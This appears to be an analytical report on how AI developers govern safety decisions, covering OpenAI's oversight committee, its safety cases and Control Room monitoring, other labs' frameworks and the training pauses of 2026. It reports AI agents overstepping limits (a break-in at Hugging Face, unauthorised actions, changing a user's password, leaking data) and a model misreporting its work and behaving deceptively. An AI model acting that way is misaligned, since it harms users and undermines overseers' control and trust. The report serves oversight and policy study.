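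The word "may" describes the SSC's role poorly, because its authority comes from the Foundation's board and an agreement with California and does not depend on whether management chooses to involve it.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than systems in aviation or nuclear power. It was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

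The proposed guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives examples:

- penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments;
- keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it;
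- tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting "blocking thresholds" for this;
- storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- setting up alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A safety case for a training run would not show that the finished model was safe for staff to use.

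By November OpenAI was requiring some safety cases in practice. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. Control Room, the system behind the 35-second stop, gives every research task an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get Control Room's permission before producing any output. If Control Room breaks down, models cannot produce output until it recovers, so nobody can escape the control by disabling it. The breakdown rule already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days.

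How well this works as an independent check depends on who approves the safety cases. OpenAI probably starts far too many such tasks for the SAG to read every case. If research managers approve them all, the system is a strong first-line control, but no one outside research judges the cases. OpenAI could instead use a cut-off like the one at Berg's bank and send only the riskier cases to someone outside research.

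### The SSC's legal footing

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed its 2025 restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the non-profit Foundation kept control of it. In return for not objecting, the two states obtained commitments about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

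- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees safety and security in how OpenAI develops and deploys models.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
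- The SSC's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information it gets.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

These commitments are harder to drop than the *Preparedness Framework*. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, so it can replace them if they defy the SSC. That power has limits in practice, since the board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 reinstated him within days.

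The memorandum mentions halting the release of a model but not halting a training run or a test. The SSC's oversight extends to development, so its approval right may cover training too. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The mission-only duty binds directors, and it is unclear whether it covers a launch that Altman approves as chief executive without involving the board. The Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not explicitly require the state's consent.

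### How independent is the SSC?

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. In the summer of 2026 he was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Every other SSC member must therefore have been a director then of the company whose launches the SSC reviews. Altman also sits on both boards. If the SSC needed the Foundation's full board to back it in a dispute with him, he would be one of the directors deciding whether to do so.

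The states had expected this overlap to shrink. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) records a commitment that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the company's board. OpenAI appears to have met this commitment about seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

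In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that training models to maximise reward could lead them to seek power and hide that they were doing so. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

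Few companies appoint a director who publicly doubts that they are managing their main risk well enough. Unlike most directors, Christiano has the technical knowledge to question a safety case himself. But he is one member of a part-time committee, and his views do not imply that he would vote to halt every launch. He believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, but that developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down when necessary.

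Money could also influence the SSC. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and pays for the Foundation's charitable grants. The SSC is not allowed to consider shareholders' profits, but the Foundation is a shareholder. A director could sincerely come to believe that a profitable launch serves the mission because it would pay for more medical research.

The SSC may also be short of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff, research access and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. If the SSC has no staff, the most likely reason is that the board has not asked for any. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the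 company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", which suggests he sees oversight as a minor part of the Foundation's work.

### What the SSC has done

When the restructuring went through, a critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other models "many" times. He said the company had not resisted.

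The SSC has therefore used its power, but it is hard to tell how much this means. About 20 months passed between the Foundation's September 2024 resolution on the SSC's authority and Kolter's testimony. If a major model appeared every 110 days or so, there would have been five or six in that time. Two formal delays would be a high rate if the SSC reviewed only those models, but a very low one if it reviewed every update. OpenAI has not published the number of reviews, the models involved, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Management may have put up no resistance because it respects the SSC, or because the delays did it little harm. There also seems to be no public record of how often the chief executive has rejected the SAG's advice.

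It is also unknown whether the SSC heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious agent activity to the test that later led to the break-in, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A committee of part-time directors can't review every such decision, so it depends on a rule requiring staff to report the serious ones. OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee the investigation after the break-in.

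On 16 November 2026 California sued the company and the Foundation under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask for the SSC's minutes and find out what the directors knew and when.

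## What do Google, Meta and other developers have in place?

Outsiders can tell who decides on a launch at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google does not name its decision-makers. Meta names them, but its risk director works for the executive who approves releases. The table uses the April 2026 frameworks for Google and Meta. For the other four companies, it uses the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, so their arrangements may have changed since.

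| Developer | Who judges the risk | Who approves a release | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not named | Not named | Escalation procedures exist, without details |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, and chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | Board oversees compliance in general |
| xAI | Only partly defined | Unclear | No reporting rules |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Designated senior executives | No clear role for a board committee |
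| Amazon | Team that runs the tests | Senior leadership | Heads of model development and security, and legal counsel |
| Nvidia | Risk teams with authority to intervene | Unclear | No clear role for a board committee |

None of the six appears to have a process for recorded, time-limited exceptions to its safety limits. Google and Meta build flexibility into the limits instead.

### Google

Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it looks for "critical" capabilities, which could lead to severe harm without safeguards, and for some "tracked" ones, which could lead to significant but less severe harm. When Google updates the model, it decides whether the changes are large enough to need a new assessment. It can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a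 few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the framework's new governance section thin. The section does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, how escalation works or what happens when teams disagree. Google presumably has internal rules on these points, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them, and California can hardly penalise a company for breaking an unpublished rule.

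Google's framework seems to have become vaguer about oversight during 2025. In scores the Future of Life Institute published that July, Google DeepMind got 50% for having oversight bodies outside the board. In December, Stelling and colleagues used the same checklist and gave it 10%, because the framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without explaining what they did.

If a model has a critical capability, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it externally. If the capability is speeding up AI research, Google must also make that judgement before "high-risk" internal use. It can keep developing the model without that judgement, as long as it considers the weights secure enough. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability, but can accept a lower one that matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities.

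When judging misuse, Google can also consider that rivals' models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a case for going ahead relies heavily on this argument. Google has not named anyone who must approve such a case.

Google can also move an early-warning threshold after a model reaches it, if staff conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from a critical capability. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but it matters who reaches that conclusion.

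DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move in early September from Google DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access.

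In principle, the move could make the team more independent, because it no longer answers to the people who build the models. But it could also create a new conflict of interest, because the team now belongs to a department that defends the company to governments and may not welcome a written finding that a model is dangerous. The team is also further from the test logs and planning meetings, so it could end up knowing less about the models.

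### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adopts a "Lines of Defense" model, its version of the three lines. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and prepares the published reports on each model. The chief AI officer supervises the director and has to provide enough staff, money and computing power. Together they assign each model a risk level before taking safeguards into account. If the level is "high", Meta can release the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate" or lower.

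The framework is inconsistent about who makes the final decision on a release. One passage lets either the director or the chief AI officer approve it, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Under both, the chief AI officer can apparently release a model over the director's objection. The director therefore resembles a first-line risk officer, who assesses risk but cannot overrule the boss they depend on for resources.

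Meta's "internal governance function" is the better candidate for a second line. It periodically reviews how the company manages risk and checks that product teams comply with the rules. Meta promises it enough access and resources, but does not specify who runs it, whom it reports to or whether it can stop a launch. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but Meta mentions no committee that receives test results.

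Meta is also developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports would go to the governance function, the director and the chief AI officer, so the chief AI officer would receive any complaints about their own conduct. Anthropic avoids this problem by sending complaints about its own risk officer to at least one board member.

At the "critical" level, where development itself could be dangerous, Meta may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It must also protect the model's weights, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". In effect, this qualifier allows an exception on grounds of cost, with no approver or end date. Strangely, it does not apply at the lower, "high" level.

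Meta promises unusually detailed reports on its releases, including how much time and access testers had and which internal processes led to the recommendation to deploy. It published the first one with its Muse Spark model in April 2026, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). These reports let outsiders see how the company reached a decision, but only afterwards.

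In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested and protected AI agents. Meta parted with them about four months later. People Matters reports that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, attributed the split to different working approaches and told Semafor that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta's AI division remained committed to work on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

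That explanation leaves open whether they disagreed about safety or something more ordinary. The hires would not have given Meta an independent risk function anyway, because two of the three founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the AI division, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to the head of a research laboratory. The loss is to the first line, but it still matters because a second line has little to review if the first line lacks people who can find a model's weaknesses.

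### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and others

Microsoft had the clearest ownership of risk among the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, and was the furthest along on internal audit. The researchers could not tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks directly or only check that staff followed procedure. Microsoft also has a chief responsible AI officer, but has not clearly defined the job.

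At Amazon, the testers must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Reporting to all three is a useful protection, because the senior vice-president runs the team that built the model. The rule doesn't cover results below the threshold, so the three might not hear about a model that falls just short.

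Nvidia describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene". It does not define the teams' roles, so it is unclear whether they can stop a launch or only raise concerns.

xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026, shows how little a published limit can mean. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework that August had no such thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether the result prompted the change. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite having committed to share those results. Its framework provides that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free not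 to.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has the committee closest to an independent risk function. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is responsible for building models. The committee receives test results at least every six months, and G42 promises yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped to write that framework, so its praise deserves some caution.

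Much less is public about the leading Chinese developers. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks, but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. These companies may have internal rules on who can stop a model, but no published framework describes them.

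### What the accord's signatories have done

On 3 December 2026, after meeting the Trump administration's AI task force, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is looser: each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

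Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the audit standards. If the auditors help write those standards, they will later be checking their own work.

Apart from agreeing to these dates, none of the six appears to have announced by 6 December that it had formed the team or hired the auditor. Their starting points differ:

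- **Anthropic** already has a safety and risk committee on its board.
- **OpenAI** has the Safety and Security Committee. Since September it has also described new technical controls, such as its Control Room system.
- **Meta** could present its internal governance function as the internal team, but has not publicly done so.
- **Google, Nvidia and SpaceX** do not seem to have published any steps of their own.

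Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the dates do not apply to them.

### How outsiders score the industry

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Risk governance is one of four equally weighted groups of criteria, and its median score was 20%. The table shows the results for nine of the twelve developers.

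| Developer | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

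Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Nvidia's 50% was partial credit for its risk teams. A company that copied the best commitment on each point would score 75% for governance, so most of the measures already appear in at least one company's commitments.

However, the overall governance score is a poor measure of independence. Under the weights published in July 2025, a full central risk function would add only about 3 percentage points to a company's governance score and less than 1 point to its total. The function is one of six items in a group that makes up a fifth of the governance score, and governance is a quarter of the total. A board committee that oversees risk decisions would add 10 points to the governance score.

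Scores based on published text will also be too low for a company with strong but private rules, and too high for one that breaks its promises. xAI scored above Google DeepMind on governance despite releasing Grok 4 without the promised results. The 75% for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is based only on the duties in its policy, without considering the co-founder's shareholding or his role leading safety work. The scores for Anthropic, Google and Meta are also out of date, since all three have replaced the versions that the study covered.

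The choice of evidence can change which company ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer scorecard, takes this broader approach. A panel of outside experts grades nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the panel uses public data and information from the companies. The panel is independent of the companies it grades, but the institute is not neutral because it campaigns on AI risk.

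Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same three led the previous edition with a C+ or a C, Fortune (2025) reported in December. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and the European developer Mistral.

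Meta's rise followed its new framework, which may have helped. But an overall grade is weak evidence of whether anyone can stop a launch. OpenAI, for example, led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers, neither of which limits its chief executive's power to decide. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

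## When have safety concerns stopped a development decision, and when have they not?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training over safety concerns, and OpenAI cancelled a launch. Executives appear to have made each of these decisions, and there is no public evidence that a risk function overruled managers who wanted to continue. In two other cases, companies reportedly went ahead despite known test failures or without a required approval.

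| Decision | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Formal say for an independent body | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee, afterwards | Microsoft | Yes, but Microsoft did not wait for approval | A later test |
| Meta releases its Muse agent, September 2026 | Apparently staff who tested it | Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly | None known | Ground lost to a start-up |
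| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Hugging Face, after the break-in, and OpenAI's own testers | OpenAI's leaders | Unclear | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | An automated monitor | OpenAI's leaders | Unclear | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Its researchers | Not public | The SSC could have halted the release | An October launch |
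| Anthropic pauses training, summer 2026 | Not public | Anthropic's management | None known | Several weeks |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases, November 2026 | Its chief executive | Its chief executive, apparently | None known | At least six weeks |

### Meta's Muse agent

Meta's AI agent Muse operates apps on a user's behalf. Meta could have released a version by the spring of 2026 but spent several more months on safety features. In tests with employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. In a later test, it changed a user's password without permission.

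Then a rival agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, became popular. The Indian Express reports that in August Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss the competitive threat. According to three unnamed people who knew about the meeting, Zuckerberg said Muse was ready for release despite the risks. Wang and Friedman knew about the recent test failures. Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

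A Meta spokesperson disputed that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse for several months "to make sure we got this right". The delay is evidence that safety concerns influenced Meta's decisions, but nobody has reported who imposed it, or whether the people who had asked for it agreed that it should end. If the unnamed sources are right, the concerns delayed the launch only until pressure from Instinct led Zuckerberg to push for it.

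Since the launch, Muse has given a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages. It has also attracted 1.8 million daily users, and it came out three weeks before OpenAI announced a competing agent, so Meta can reasonably regard the decision as a success so far.

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk does not appear in the account. One possible reason is that Meta's framework covers catastrophic risks, which do not include a changed password. If so, the person with the most relevant job may have had no formal say. The board saw a demonstration of Muse in February, but there is no report that it saw the later test results.

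### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve either company's release of their most capable models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed them.

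According to a 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

The same account describes two other disputes over the safety board. In late 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023 Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told her he did not know where Altman had got that idea. These stories come largely from people who opposed Altman in the later fight over his job, and honest confusion could explain some of them.

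The safety board had the kind of veto that most risk functions lack, but a product team could launch without anyone checking that the board had approved. OpenAI has since closed a similar gap in its research systems, where Control Room blocks agent tasks that lack an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) notes that OpenAI's public products run on separate infrastructure. A similar automatic check there could keep a new model offline until the system found a signed approval.

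### OpenAI's two training pauses

Hugging Face had detected the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from producing output for any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later assessed the jobs and let them resume one by one, Help Net Security reports. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, was a further step.

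Altman presented that pause as the company's own choice. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, he said that progress had sped up and that OpenAI had committed to intervene when capabilities outran its ability to keep models safe. The tighter restrictions on Astra look more like the effect of a written limit. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) normally makes such findings, but public accounts attribute this one only to OpenAI.

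OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covered, and many Astra jobs were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August.

The second pause followed the September incident, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider reports that another AI model, which monitors training, detected the problem. The monitor can order a single job to stop, but management presumably made the decision to halt training and evaluation of all the most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

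Infocom reports that OpenAI later cited the halt as a safety decision that had put it at a competitive disadvantage, because it could not know whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic revealed its first pause only after the fact. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

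The dates suggest that this pause was under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic expressed that confidence in its guardrails. The pause and the statement may be compatible if the company was referring only to guardrails on finished models, not on models in training. Outsiders could not have asked about this because they did not know about the pause.

In November Anthropic postponed the start of its next large training run from that month to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security or safety problem had prompted the delay, and wrote of "costly delays" from holding models back, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and gave no sign that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board had required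 them.

This delay is the best evidence that executives will sometimes slow down before anything goes wrong. It came within days of Anthropic's stock market debut, when shareholders would probably have preferred faster progress. But Amodei also had a reason to delay, because he had called in September for the whole industry to slow down and the delay made that call more credible. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

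If a major model appears about every 110 days, OpenAI's two-week pause took up about 13% of that interval and its 11-day pause about 10%, while Anthropic's six weeks would take up about 38%.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when the model was days or weeks from release, in a decision reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal called it a rare instance of a major AI company calling off a release over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honesty (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It is unclear who made the decision or whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) took part.

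OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time, just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later GPT-6 models from it, using reinforcement learning that rewards better behaviour.

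OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work or acts without permission, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. A harder test would be whether the company would cancel a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

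On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about its model designs. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face break-in. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal.

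OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three published, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

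The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR and had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. He says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
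- **Balesni** had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year before, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

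Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing trade secrets or private employment matters. It may also have used a real but minor breach to remove people it found difficult.

A board committee could settle the question by reviewing the evidence confidentially. The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC and the SAG, among others, but neither body has publicly reported reviewing the case. OpenAI could require the SSC's consent before dismissing anyone who assesses risk or works with outside evaluators. That would go further than the bank standards, which give only the head of risk this protection.

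Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI's support for open discussion proves little, because the company would express it whether or not it meant it. thezvi suggests watching whether OpenAI writes the clear rules the researchers had requested on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, which has not happened so far. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

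OpenAI had similarly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner blames his dismissal on taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi.

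OpenAI has also changed its head of preparedness without telling the public. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in July 2024 and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the post in 2025, apparently by choice. A bank that followed the Basel Committee's guidance would have announced a removal like Mądry's.

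### The removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, reportedly played a key part in the removal but then supported Altman's return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

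A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. But the directors reportedly doubted his candour about, among other things, the Deployment Safety Board, and directors need to be able to trust such information to oversee safety.

The directors had full legal authority to remove the chief executive and did so, but they could not make the decision last. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, but the company might have collapsed if the directors had persisted. There is no public sign that they first tried a smaller step, such as halting launches until someone had confirmed that each had the safety board's approval. Staff and investors would have found it harder to revolt over such a halt than over the loss of their chief executive.

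### Why concerns fail to constrain decisions

Safety staff often get involved too late. Jain described a trade-off in training GPT-6.1 Astra between keeping the model within its authorised task and preventing "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI reduced the laziness, but the model overstepped its authority. By the time the company ran its release tests, it had to choose between launching a flawed model and cancelling the launch. A risk function that had approved the training plan might have asked for a test of overstepping after the first few days of training.

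OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's first pause came even later, after models had broken into other organisations' systems or acted without authority. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

A formal power of approval may also have little force against a more senior executive, especially one who controls the approver's job. Meta's framework lets the chief AI officer, Wang, refuse to release a model, but the reported August meeting was with Zuckerberg, the chief executive who had hired him. If Zuckerberg wanted a launch, Wang's approval was in practice closer to advice.

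Competition means a company loses more by holding back over safety concerns, and it cannot easily check whether its rivals are holding back too. In June 2026 Anthropic again argued against pausing alone. Quartz (2026) reports that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other's compliance. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

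The argument is sound, but it proves less than executives might like. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused that summer without any means of verification and remained among the leaders. Developers seem able to pause briefly without falling far behind, even when rivals continue. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Both companies endorsed it. A head of risk who asks for a two-week pause can now cite the companies' pauses as precedents, although they would be weaker support for a year-long one.

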